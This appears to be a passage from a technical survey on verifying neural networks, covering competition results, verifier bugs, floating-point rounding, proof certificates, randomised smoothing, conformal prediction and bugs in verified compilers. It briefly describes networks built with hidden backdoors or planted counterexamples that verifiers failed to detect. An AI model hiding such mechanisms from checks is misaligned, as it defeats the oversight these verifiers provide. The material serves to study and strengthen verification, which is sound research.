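Approximation errors can build up because the region calculated for one step is the starting point for the next. If each step made the region 1% too wide, it would be 1.6 times its correct width after 50 steps and 145 times after 500. The benchmark for balancing a pole on a cart has 500 steps, and the tool CORA proved it only after shrinking each range of starting values to 40% of its original width. In another benchmark, a small drone must reach a set height and stay there. CORA proved this in 33 seconds, while CROWN-Reach, a relative of α,β-CROWN, divided the starting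 states into 1,024 parts and took 58 minutes.

Training can also shorten verification. In a navigation benchmark, CORA took 412 seconds to verify a robot controller trained the usual way, on single points, but 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on whole sets of inputs.

The result also depends on how a tool models the control loop. Three tools proved that a pendulum controller meets its specification, but the fourth, immrax, found a violation. Both answers can be right, because the benchmark updates the controller's output every 0.05 seconds, whereas immrax models a controller that responds continuously.

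Each controller has at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. The 2026 edition reused the 12 benchmarks from 2025, and the returning tools settled essentially the same questions as before. A spacecraft docking problem again went unsolved. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to a nonlinear requirement that the spacecraft obey a speed limit that depends on its distance from the target.

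### Attempts on language models

The safeNLP proofs cover only a small classifier that reads sentence embeddings, not Sentence-BERT, the much larger language model that produces them.

Researchers have begun to apply similar methods to the inside of language models. *ZonoGPT* (2026), which Ladner and colleagues cite, proposes a way of representing sets of values for verifying large GPT models. Researchers often study how a transformer works one input at a time. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses a generalisation of zonotopes to extend such findings to all nearby inputs. Its experiments include a transformer with 1,218 parameters that reads four tokens, and GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 124 million parameters.

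In this work, "nearby" means that each number in the tokens' embeddings may change by a small amount, so the embedding gap arises again. Suppose a token's embedding is (0.2, 0.5), the nearest other token is at (0.4, 0.1), and each number may change by 0.01. The region then contains infinitely many vectors but only one token, so a proof for it would not cover a prompt with even one word changed. Including the other token would require allowing changes of 0.4, which would leave far more of the network's values undecided.

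## Errors in network verifiers, and proofs that can be rechecked

A claimed proof is harder to check than a counterexample, because most verifiers report that a property is proved without returning the proof. A verifier is a large program that often relies on a GPU library and a commercial optimiser, and a bug in any of these can make it report a false property as proved.

### Wrong answers in the 2026 competition

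In the regular track of VNN-COMP 2026, Ladner and colleagues penalised 1,135 answers from eight of the 13 tools:

| Tool | Penalties | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | safeNLP (661) and 16 others |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | safeNLP (86), SoundnessBench (8) |
| nnenum | 58 | safeNLP (54) and three others |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | Distribution shifts (7), ACAS Xu (3) |
| SobolBox | 2 | Image generators |
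| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

The published counts combine refuted proofs with counterexamples that were missing or failed the organisers' check, so they don't show how many false proofs there were.

Most of the penalties went to Agate, an early version of a new tool. A last-minute bug in the code that writes out Agate's counterexamples made them invalid. On safeNLP, where Agate received 661 penalties, α,β-CROWN found 662 valid counterexamples, so Agate had probably found real ones and recorded them wrongly. But the bug can't explain all the penalties. On the image generator benchmark, Agate received penalties for 18 of the 21 instances, while α,β-CROWN proved that the property holds for eight. If those eight proofs are right, at most 13 of the properties are false, so at least five of Agate's penalties were for counterexamples that don't exist.

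The competition report gives no cause for NeuralSAT's penalties, but they changed the ranking. If the tool had returned "unknown" for the 86 safeNLP instances, it would have scored 89.2 on that benchmark instead of 0, and finished third, ahead of PyRAT.

A result credited as a proof may not be one. SobolBox samples a network's outputs, searches near the extremes, and reports a property as proved if the range it has found contains no violation. The true range may be wider, and SobolBox's developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". The organisers credited SobolBox with 204 proofs. On the image generators it got credit for nine, one more than any other tool, because nobody found a counterexample to any of those nine results.

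### Test questions with known answers

In 2023, Marabou reported every property in the competition's vision transformer benchmark as proved, and no participant found a counterexample. These results later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) therefore built *SoundnessBench*, a set of test questions whose answers are known in advance.

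They choose a random point near a corner of the box of permitted inputs and train the network to misclassify it. At the same time, they repeatedly attack the network and train it to answer correctly at the points the attacks find. These aims conflict, so the wrong class's score needs to be only slightly higher than the correct class's at the planted point. Finally, they discard any planted counterexample that can be found by a much stronger attack, which takes 5,000 steps from each of 1,000 starting points. This left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 small networks.

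α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou all claimed to prove some of these false properties. The first two went wrong on networks with average pooling, which replaces each window of numbers with its average. For the list 1, 2, 3, 4 and a window of two numbers, moving the window one place at a time gives 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5. Moving it two places gives 1.5 and 3.5. Both tools calculate bounds with a library called auto_LiRPA, which assumed that the window always moves by its own width. When it didn't, the library silently returned wrong bounds. On one network, α,β-CROWN "proved" all nine false properties when it split on neurons, and six of them when it split on inputs.

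The library's developers fixed the bug after Zhou and colleagues sent them the test cases. Comparing the two verifiers might never have revealed it, because both used the faulty code. Marabou's developers still don't know why it produced false proofs on vision transformers and a network with tanh, but they suspect its connection to the optimiser Gurobi.

PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou produced no false results, but a verifier that runs out of time also passes this test. On the simplest convolutional networks, PyRAT proved only 25% of the properties without a planted counterexample, compared with 45% for α,β-CROWN.

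The competition now includes a version of SoundnessBench. Kaulen and colleagues explain that every property in the 2025 version was false, so a tool could avoid mistakes by never claiming a proof. The 2026 version also contains properties that appear to be true, and five tools each proved 14 of its 60 properties. vibecheck found 39 counterexamples without a penalty. α,β-CROWN, whose team proposed the benchmark, found 45 but received its only penalty on this benchmark.

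The SAT ReLU benchmark uses 100 random logic puzzles like those in the proof that verification is NP-hard. Each puzzle has 2 to 100 variables, and half of the puzzles have a solution. Each puzzle becomes a network and a property that is false exactly when the puzzle has a solution. Four tools answered all 100 correctly. SuperSimple answered 65 correctly and received 14 penalties, so even a deliberately simple verifier can go wrong. But these networks have only a single hidden layer of ReLUs, so they could not have exposed the pooling bug.

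### Proofs over the reals and programs that round

A verifier without bugs can still be wrong about the program that runs, because most verifiers treat a network as a function of exact real numbers. Suppose a classifier scores "boot" as (2²⁴ + x) − 2²⁴, where x lies between 0.6 and 1, and "bag" as ½. Over the reals, the boot score is x, so the classifier always chooses boot. In 32-bit floating point, 2²⁴ + x rounds to 2²⁴, so the boot score is 0 and the classifier always chooses bag.

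In 2021, Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed that this can happen with networks that nobody had designed to deceive a verifier. A complete verifier had reported that a trained network was robust around certain pictures, but they found nearby pictures that the network misclassified when it ran. The same year, Dániel Zombori and colleagues built a network with a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that changes its decisions, and a complete verifier failed to detect it. They proposed changing the weights by tiny amounts as a defence.

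Jia and Rinard searched for images on which robustness only just held. Rounding is less of a threat when the margin is large, but someone still has to prove a bound on the rounding error of the program that runs.

The competition faces the same problem when it checks counterexamples. Suppose a property requires a score never to exceed 1, and a tool submits an input with a score of 0.99995. Earlier competitions allowed a small tolerance and would have accepted this input as a counterexample, even if another tool had correctly proved the property. In 2026, the input had to meet the specification's conditions for a counterexample exactly, and the organisers recomputed the score with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime. The input in this example would still earn its points, but it would not refute the other tool's proof.

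Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't fully solve the problem, because ONNX Runtime also rounds. If it returns 1.000001, the exact score could still be 1, and a verifier that correctly proved the property over the reals would be penalised. Using the same version of ONNX Runtime each time makes the verdict repeatable, but another program could return a different score for the same input.

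A verifier can allow for its own rounding by always rounding lower limits down and upper limits up. In the boot example, 2²⁴ + x then lies between 2²⁴ and 2²⁴ + 2, so the boot score lies between 0 and 2. This range contains both the real score and the machine's 0, and the verifier doesn't report that boot always wins. PyRAT's developers say it is sound for floating point on ordinary processors. They don't make this claim for GPUs, which PyRAT can also use, and PyRAT's 2026 entry ran on a server with a GPU.

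Rounding outwards guarantees that the range contains the exact real result, but a program that adds in a different order may return something outside it. Suppose the verifier computes the boot score as (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + x. It gets a range of about 0.6 to 1 and proves that boot wins. If a compiler then regroups the sum as (2²⁴ + x) − 2²⁴, the program returns 0. Szász and colleagues proved that interval analysis and its variants can miss such results, and argued that covering them would take far more computation. Users of outward rounding therefore still have to trust that the program uses the order and precision assumed in the proof.

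### Certificates

A simpler program can recheck a proof if the verifier records it as a certificate. Take the constraints x ≤ 1 and −x ≤ −2. The second means that x is at least 2, so no x satisfies both. Adding the left sides and the right sides gives

0 ≤ −1

which is false. By a result called Farkas' lemma, whenever a finite set of linear inequalities has no solution, there are multipliers, none of them negative, with which the inequalities add up to a contradiction of this kind. These multipliers are the certificate. Finding them may take a long search, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition.

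For a ReLU network, the verifier needs one such contradiction for each case it has split the problem into. In the earlier example, x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, the output is ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and the goal is to prove that the output never exceeds 2.5. The certificate shows that an output of at least 2.5 leads to a contradiction in each of the three cases. In the first case, q stands for ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and the second inequality is the straight-line bound on q.

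| Case | Inequalities to add | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 | −q ≤ −2.5; q − ½x₁ + ½x₂ ≤ 1; ½ times x₁ ≤ 1; ½ times −x₂ ≤ 1 | 0 ≤ −0.5 |
| x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0 | −x₁ − x₂ ≤ −2.5; x₁ ≤ 1; x₂ ≤ 1 | 0 ≤ −0.5 |
| x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 | −2x₁ ≤ −2.5; 2 times x₁ ≤ 1 | 0 ≤ −0.5 |

The checker confirms that the cases cover every input, that each inequality follows from the network, the property or the case, and that the sums are right. It doesn't matter how the verifier found the multipliers.

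The multipliers don't have to be exact either. If rounding turned the 2 in the last row into 1.99, the sum would be −0.01x₁ ≤ −0.51. This is still impossible, because x₁ is at most 1, so the left side is at least −0.01. The verifier can therefore search in fast floating-point arithmetic while the checker uses exact fractions.

Omri Isac and colleagues added certificates of this kind to Marabou in 2022. On networks for aircraft collision avoidance, Marabou produced proofs in almost all cases and took little extra time. But the proofs can be large. Reluplex averaged 1,240 splits on the ACAS Xu property about an aircraft straight ahead, which would leave 1,241 final cases. If each case needed one multiplier for each of the 300 neurons, a certificate would contain about 370,000 numbers, or about 3 megabytes at eight bytes each. A proof with a million splits would take about 2.4 gigabytes.

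As Zhou and colleagues point out, a verifier that produces its own proofs doesn't help to check other verifiers. Hai Duong, ThanhVu Nguyen and Matthew Dwyer addressed this in a 2025 NeurIPS paper with a proof format that different verifiers can share. It records the tree of cases. In the example above, the tree splits on the first neuron and then, if that neuron is on, splits on the second. The file is short, but the checker itself has to prove that each final case is impossible. Duong and colleagues proved their checking algorithm correct and tested it on 400 problems with 16 networks. If such a checker calls an outside optimiser to settle the cases, users have to trust the optimiser too.

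VNN-COMP doesn't yet require certificates. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring them for every claimed proof as a longer-term goal.

### Verifying the checker

A checker can have bugs too. The original checker for Marabou's certificates was written in C++, so users had to trust its code and arithmetic. Remi Desmartin and colleagues wrote another in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover, and proved that the new checker accepts only valid certificates. Users of the new checker have to trust Imandra instead of the C++ code.

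James Tobler and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to a program that certifies individual predictions. The program works with networks whose scores are designed to change slowly as the input changes. If the winning score's lead can fall by at most L per unit of change in the input, and the lead on some input is greater than Lε, then no change of size ε or less to that input can alter the decision.

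Calculating L requires a limit on how much each table of weights can stretch its input. Earlier programs often estimated this with power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the table and measures how much it grows. A table that doubles the first of two numbers and leaves the second alone can stretch a vector by a factor of at most 2. Starting from (1, 1), power iteration gives 1.58, then 1.84, then 1.96. A program that stopped there would certify a lead of 1.97 against changes of size 1, although such a change could reduce the lead by 2.

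Tobler and colleagues showed that existing certifiers could wrongly certify predictions in some circumstances. They wrote their own in Dafny, a language that uses an SMT solver to check programs against their specifications, and proved that it never wrongly certifies a prediction. The proof assumes that Dafny and its solver are correct. It also treats numbers as exact reals, so the network's own rounding could still make a certification wrong.

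### One definition to run and to verify

A valid certificate can be about the wrong network. Some export tools record only the operations that PyTorch performs during one run. Suppose a model uses different calculations for bright and dark pictures, and a developer exports it while running it on a dark one. The exported network then contains only the calculation for dark pictures. A verifier could prove the exported network robust and produce a valid certificate, but the proof would not cover how the original model processes bright pictures.

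TorchLean, the framework for defining networks inside Lean, avoids this by using one definition throughout. According to George and colleagues, a programmer defines the network in a style similar to PyTorch, and TorchLean translates it into a computation graph. It uses the same graph to run the network, calculate gradients for training, bound the outputs and check certificates. An outside verifier can still do the computationally intensive search, but Lean accepts the result only after checking it against this graph.

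The definition also includes the shape of every array. If one layer produces 512 numbers and the next takes 784, Lean rejects the network before it runs. George and colleagues proved that TorchLean calculates the correct gradient for a whole network if each operation in its graph has a correct derivative.

A developer who trained a network in PyTorch still has to import it into TorchLean, and a mistake in the import would make Lean check the wrong network. The GPU kernels also remain part of the trusted base.

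## Guarantees drawn from samples

Most networks in use are too large for the verifiers in these competitions, but anyone who can run a network can test it. Under the right conditions, a theorem turns the test results into a bound that holds with a stated confidence.

### Counting clean tests

Suppose a network fails on a fraction p of the inputs it receives. It passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.1% and n = 3,000, this is just under 5%. If a network passes 3,000 tests without a failure, then either its failure rate is below 0.1% or the tester has had luck of a kind that occurs less than 5% of the time. Statisticians say that the failure rate is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. In general, n clean tests give a bound at 95% confidence of about

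3/n

because (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e⁻ᵖⁿ, and e⁻³ is about 0.05. To support a failure rate of one in a billion, a tester would need about three billion clean tests.

This bound does not depend on the network's size or structure, but it does depend on how the tests are chosen. The tests must be independent, and consecutive frames from one video are not. Passing a fixed set of tests also does not support the bound if a developer corrected the network until it passed them.

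The bound also fails when the inputs change. Suppose a classifier gets every snowy picture wrong and every other picture right, and one picture in 2,000 is snowy. Its failure rate is 0.05%, which is below 0.1%, and it has a 22% chance of passing 3,000 tests. If in winter a fifth of the pictures are snowy, the failure rate rises to 20%.

An adversary chooses inputs deliberately, not at random. Java's Math.abs returns a negative number for only one input in 4.3 billion, but a caller who passes that input makes it fail every time. In a network, the failing inputs can be even rarer. An attacker can switch off the earlier neuron with 784 weights by changing every pixel by 0.01. Random changes of up to that size typically move the neuron's sum by about 0.008, far less than the 0.2 needed to switch it off, so a billion random tests would almost certainly all leave it on.

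### Randomised smoothing

An attacker can choose how to alter a picture but cannot control the random noise that the defender adds afterwards. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) relies on this and uses random samples to derive a guarantee against every small change to the picture.

Their method builds a new classifier g from an existing classifier f. The new classifier returns the class that f is most likely to choose after random noise is added to the picture. The noise for each pixel comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If f chooses the top class with probability p, and p is more than ½, then g returns that class for every picture closer to the original than

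R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, so R is about 0.64. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixels, whose values lie between 0 and 1. In a 784-pixel picture, an attacker limited to a distance of 0.64 can change one pixel by 163 grey levels or every pixel by nearly six.

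The proof uses the worst possible f. A region containing 90% of the noisy copies loses the most of them when the picture moves if it consists of everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to the movement. This boundary is 1.28 standard deviations, or 0.64, from the picture. If the attacker moves the picture 0.3 towards it, the boundary is 0.34 away, or 0.68 standard deviations, and the region still contains Φ(0.68), or 75%, of the noisy copies. The share falls to half only when the picture has moved 0.64. Because such an f could exist, nobody can prove a larger radius from p alone.

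For a real network, p has to be estimated. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies of each picture to pick the likely top class, then another 100,000 to find a lower limit on p. The chance of a wrong certificate was at most 0.1%. The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if f chooses the same class for all 100,000, the lower limit on p is only about 0.99993, so the radius can't exceed about 3.8σ.

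The guarantee applies to g, but the original classifier f may still change its output when one pixel changes, so a developer who wants the guarantee has to deploy g. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) notes that g has no closed form and that a program can only estimate its output by sampling. With 100 noisy copies per picture, Cohen and colleagues could make a prediction in 0.15 seconds, but the program returned no prediction for 12% of pictures. With 10,000 copies, that share fell to 1%.

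### Results on large image classifiers

Cohen and colleagues used a 50-layer network on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They reached a certified accuracy of 49% at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 19% at 2.0. Certifying one photograph took 110 seconds.

These figures are hard to compare with the deterministic certified accuracies from the verifier competition, which are measured with a separate limit on the change to each pixel. An ImageNet picture has 150,528 colour values, and changing each by one level out of 255 moves the picture a Euclidean distance of about 1.5. A certificate at radius 0.5 therefore doesn't cover a one-level change to every value, but does cover larger changes to a few pixels.

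The classifier f also has to recognise noisy pictures, which ordinary training doesn't prepare it to do. In 2022, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues dealt with this by first cleaning each noisy copy with a diffusion model, a network that generates pictures by removing noise, so developers can use a classifier that someone else has already trained. But the cleaned pictures can differ from those the classifier learned from. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, train the classifier on the cleaning errors that confuse it most, and report the best certified accuracy on ImageNet at the time.

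The amount of computation is still an obstacle. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) reports that smoothing typically takes tens of thousands of runs per input, and that replacing most of the sampling with calculation cuts the computation nearly tenfold. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) used 2,000 runs per picture for ordinary smoothing on ImageNet. With σ = 0.5, this reached a certified accuracy of 56.08% at the small radius of 0.14. For comparison, the paper cites a deterministic method that reached 35.0% with a single run, on a different network.

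They also propose a test that needs much less computation but gives a weaker guarantee. They use a calibration set of pictures to choose a threshold, then approve or reject each new picture after running the network on one noisy copy. Choosing the class takes another 50 runs. The test approved 56.11% of pictures, while ordinary smoothing certified 70.06%, counting both correct and incorrect classifications.

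Ordinary smoothing gives a guarantee about each picture. The test that needs less computation guarantees only an average. Even if an attacker alters every future picture within the radius, the test should wrongly approve a changed prediction for at most 5% of them. These errors could all fall in one class, so if that class made up a tenth of the pictures, the test could wrongly approve changed predictions for up to half of that class and still meet the 5% limit.

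### Conformal prediction in network verifiers

The calibration step in this test is a form of conformal prediction. Suppose a program measures 99 errors and then one more under the same conditions. Each of the 100 errors is equally likely to be the largest, so the last one has at most a 1% chance of exceeding all the others. This holds for any distribution of errors.

The verifier NNV and its successor n2v, both from Vanderbilt University, use conformal prediction on networks that are too large for exact analysis. Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, describe the steps:

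1. NNV tries random inputs from the permitted region, looking for a counterexample.
2. If it finds none, it trains a simpler model to imitate the network.
3. It measures the simpler model's errors on a fresh random sample and uses them to set an error limit.
4. It calculates a set of outputs from the simpler model and the error limit. If nothing in this set breaks the property, NNV reports that the property holds.

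The guarantee is that, with at least 99.9% confidence over the random draw of the calibration sample, a new random input has at least a 99.9% chance of producing an output inside the set. If the error limit is the largest error in a sample of m, the confidence is 1 − 0.999ᵐ, so 6,905 samples are enough. If the limit is the second-largest error, 9,230 are needed, the number Tumlin and colleagues used.

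They tested the method on TinyYOLO, a network that detects objects in pictures, with changes of up to 1/255 to each value. NNV took about two minutes to check each of the three properties they tried, and reported that all three held.

A "probabilistic guarantee" of this kind allows up to 0.1% of the region, as measured by the sampling distribution, to violate the property, whereas an ordinary proof allows none. VNN-COMP does not score the weaker result separately. In the competition report by Ladner and colleagues, NNV's developers describe the conformal method as giving "only probabilistic guarantees".

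For a single property, plain sampling gives an equally strong guarantee. If 6,905 random inputs produce no violation, a tester can say with 99.9% confidence that at most 0.1% of the region violates the property, without training a second model. The conformal method is more useful when the set of outputs is needed again, for example to check several properties or as input to a later stage of analysis. *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (2023) applies the same idea to control systems and shows that conformal prediction can be treated as a case of scenario optimisation, which draws guarantees from randomly sampled constraints.

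### Proving average performance from a network's internals

Sampling makes no use of how a network works. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to identify the algorithm that a network's weights implement. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to use such knowledge to prove a lower bound on average accuracy.

Researchers trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible sequences, few enough to test them all. The models were right on 99.92% of sequences on average.

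Each model has one attention head, which assigns a weight to each of the four numbers and combines information from them in proportion to those weights. Gross and colleagues found that the head gives larger numbers more weight and copies the number with the most weight to the output. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies its weight by about 3.4, so 50 gets nearly 500 times as much weight as 45.

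This structure reduces the number of cases to check. In the sequence 7, 20, 50, 31, the largest number is 50 and the last is 31. Gross and colleagues proved that the model must be right on this sequence if it is right on every sequence that has the same largest and last numbers and whose other entries include at most one of 7 and 20. The number of cases then grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of the fourth power. Replacing parts of the model with simple approximations, and assuming the worst case for whatever they leave out, shortens the proof further.

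| Proof | Approximate operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check cases with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Shorter proof with approximations | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without a refinement for sums | 2 million | 34.9% |

The last row shows how much a proof can lose by bounding related quantities separately, as interval arithmetic does. The refinement avoids some of this loss by splitting off the part of a term that depends on the shared variable.

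Gross and colleagues identify leftover noise as the main obstacle to extending their proofs to larger models. When they approximated several matrices separately, each error was small, but the worst-case combination was orders of magnitude larger than the real combined error. They suspect that the reason these errors don't build up often has no short explanation, in which case a short proof would have to assume that they do.

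Plain sampling gives a much tighter bound here. If a model makes two mistakes on 3,000 random sequences, its accuracy is above 99.79% with 95% confidence. The proof that accuracy is at least 95.3% needs no confidence level and, by the paper's count, takes less computation than 3,000 runs, excluding the researchers' work in understanding the model. Like sampling, though, it bounds only average accuracy, and it would allow nearly 790,000 sequences to fail.

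*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents another use for the method, which is to judge explanations of networks. A more faithful explanation should lead to a tighter bound, and a simpler explanation should lead to a shorter proof. The paper also lists follow-up work from 2024 and 2025.

### Estimates without proof

Gross and colleagues suggest estimating what typically happens, instead of proving what happens in the worst case, as one way round the noise problem. The Alignment Research Center, which funded their project, had already begun to study such estimates. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) proposes treating two quantities as independent unless someone gives a reason to think otherwise.

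Suppose two neurons compute x₁ + x₂ and x₁ + x₃, where the inputs are independent standard normal variables. Each neuron is on when its sum is positive, which happens for half of all inputs. Both would be on for a quarter of inputs if the neurons were independent, but they share x₁, so their correlation is ½. Accounting for this raises the estimate to a third, which is exact. The calculation needs no samples, but if it overlooked the correlation, its answer would be wrong and there would be no bound on the error.

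Christiano and colleagues listed properties that a general method of this kind should have and reported that no existing candidate had all of them. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) develops another requirement, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) gives a more practical result. For a network of fully connected layers with random weights, it presents a method that uses those weights to estimate the network's average output over normally distributed inputs. The method starts with the mean and correlations of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes them, adding higher-order statistics when more precision is needed.

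Sampling needs about 1/ε² runs to reach a typical error of ε, so halving the error takes four times as many runs. Each run through layers of n neurons takes about n² operations, so sampling takes about n²/ε² in total. The new method takes only about n/ε², roughly n times fewer. The theorem covers networks with a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions, for sufficiently small ε. In experiments on ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method outperformed sampling across a wide range of amounts of computation, sometimes by a factor of more than 100.

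The advantage was greater for rare events. Finding one failure that occurs once in a billion inputs takes about a billion runs of the network with sampling, while a calculation can estimate the failure's probability without an observed example. The team hopes developers can eventually use such estimates in training to make catastrophic outputs much rarer.

The error bound in Wu and colleagues' theorem is an average over random choices of the weights, so it does not certify any one network. It also does not cover trained networks, because training creates structure that random weights lack. By contrast, 3,000 clean tests give a valid bound for any fixed network, including one with a hidden backdoor, provided future inputs resemble the tests.

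## Bugs found by testing and in deployed systems

A single failed test proves that a system has a fault, while passing tests can only put a limit on its failure rate. Testers have found hundreds of faults in compilers. They have also tested CompCert and other systems with machine-checked proofs, and the faults they found there show what the proofs did not cover.

### Random C programs

*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs for testing compilers. Several compilers translate each program, and each compiled version prints a checksum, a number calculated from the final values of the program's global variables. If one version prints a different checksum from the others, its compiler is probably wrong. This method, called differential testing, doesn't require knowing the correct checksum. It would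 miss a mistake that every compiler made, but Yang and colleagues never saw even two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output.

Correct compilers can also produce different results from the same program. The C standard has 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, such as signed integer overflow, and leaves 52 other choices to the compiler. A test program that depended on any of these would raise false alarms. Csmith therefore analyses each program while generating it, throws away unsafe fragments, and adds run-time checks to arithmetic that might overflow.

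Over three years, the team tested 11 compilers and reported more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM. Every compiler crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. GCC's developers considered 25 of the bugs serious enough to block a release.

The most common cause was a faulty check of a rewrite's precondition. For example, LLVM simplifies the condition "x = c₁ or x < c₂" to "x < c₂" when c₁ is less than c₂. It should have left "x = 0 or x < −3" alone, since 0 is not less than −3. But the code compared the constants as unsigned 32-bit numbers, which made −3 into 4,294,967,293, so LLVM wrongly dropped the test for 0. The rule is valid, so a proof of the rule alone, like those from TensorRight, would not have revealed the bug.

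LLVM 1.9 miscompiled about 2,000 in a million random programs, and LLVM 2.8 about two. But LLVM's developers had been fixing the bugs that Csmith exposed, so this drop is weaker evidence of improvement on other kinds of program.

The team also found that adding 10,000 random programs to GCC's own test suite raised the share of lines of GCC's code that ran at least once only from 75.13% to 75.58%. Csmith nevertheless found bugs that the suite had missed. A line of code can work for one program and fail for another, so even a suite that runs every line can miss bugs.

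### What testers found in CompCert

Yang and colleagues spent about six processor-years testing CompCert and found six bugs that made it silently produce wrong code. All six were in unproved parts of the front end, which prepares the program's text for the proved passes. One test function returned the value of −1 <= (1 && x). In C, 1 && x is either 0 or 1, so the comparison is always true and the function should return 1. The version compiled by CompCert returned 0, as it would if the comparison treated −1 as the unsigned number 4,294,967,295. CompCert's theorem did not rule out these bugs because it only guarantees that the later passes preserve the program they receive. Partly in response, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to cover conversions of this kind.

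Two more bugs came from the formal definition of PowerPC assembly. One of its instructions takes a 16-bit offset, which can't go below −32,768, but the definition left out this limit. CompCert could therefore generate the instruction with an offset of −44,432 without contradicting its proof. The assembler rejected the instruction, so no faulty program resulted.

The testers found no wrong-code bugs in CompCert's middle end, which contains most of the optimisations. All the other compilers had bugs there, including at least 49 of the 79 in GCC. By early 2011, Csmith could no longer find any wrong code from CompCert's development version. The same tests had exposed wrong code in each commercial compiler within hours, so CompCert's result is good evidence that the proof prevents ordinary optimiser bugs. CompCert's proof also covers floating-point arithmetic, which makes up most of a neural network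 written in C, but Csmith did not generate any.

*The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) examines the bugs found in CompCert and in two research versions of it. None was in the proved parts. Most were at the end of compilation, where unproved code expands some instructions into several simpler ones and prints the result as text. In one case, it printed the inputs of a fused multiply-add in the wrong order. Swapping the last two inputs, for example, would turn 2 × 3 + 4 into 2 × 4 + 3, giving 11 instead of 10. On four kinds of processor, CompCert generated wrong code for copying a block of memory because of a mistaken check on whether two registers were the same. Bugs like these can survive for a long time because few programs use the affected instructions, and nobody had tested the printing code systematically.

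Other mistakes were in CompCert's definition of assembly language, which lists the registers that each compound instruction overwrites. The lists were incomplete for three processor families. This seems to have caused no wrong code, because CompCert never kept lasting values in the missing registers. But a developer could have added an optimisation that used those registers for such values and proved it correct, and the compiler would still have produced wrong code.

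Rocq has had about one critical bug a year, but Monniaux and Boulmé found no sign that any had affected CompCert. They also found no bugs caused by the tool that turns Rocq code into a running compiler. They observe that academic researchers give much attention to removing the need to trust this tool. They argue that testing CompCert's definition of assembly language against real processors would do more for reliability. Users can also limit themselves to the features that the proof covers. The developers of TELEPERM XS, a safety control platform for nuclear plants, compile with CompCert but strictly avoid its unproved extensions, according to *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026).

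### Three verified distributed systems

Errors turned up in similar places in a different kind of software. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems that keep copies of the same data on several servers. Their developers had proved that the servers follow a protocol for keeping the copies consistent. The study found 16 bugs:

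| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unproved code that connects the proved part to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi erased its old copy of the data before safely saving the new one, so a crash in between lost data |
| Verification tools | 3 | Incompatible libraries could make IronFleet's tools accept an incorrect program |
| Specifications | 2 | A check in Chapar tested the wrong variable and so could never fail |

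Fonseca and colleagues searched for more than eight months and looked specifically for protocol mistakes, but found none. Mature systems without proofs have many such mistakes. Nine of the 11 bugs in the connecting code made servers crash or hang. IronFleet, which had the fewest unproved components, had no bugs of this kind.

One of the 11 bugs arose in code generated from a proved function. If a Verdi server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, another server would try to list the missing entries and run out of stack memory. Like CompCert's theorem, Verdi's proof did not account for memory limits.

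The other specification bug is open to dispute. IronFleet's servers could recognise duplicate requests, but its specification did not require this. If the network delivered a client's request to add 10 to an account twice, a server could add 20 and still meet the specification. The testers disabled duplicate detection by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and did not consider this property part of what they had set out to prove. Whether or not the omission counts as a bug, users could not rely on the proof for protection against duplicates.

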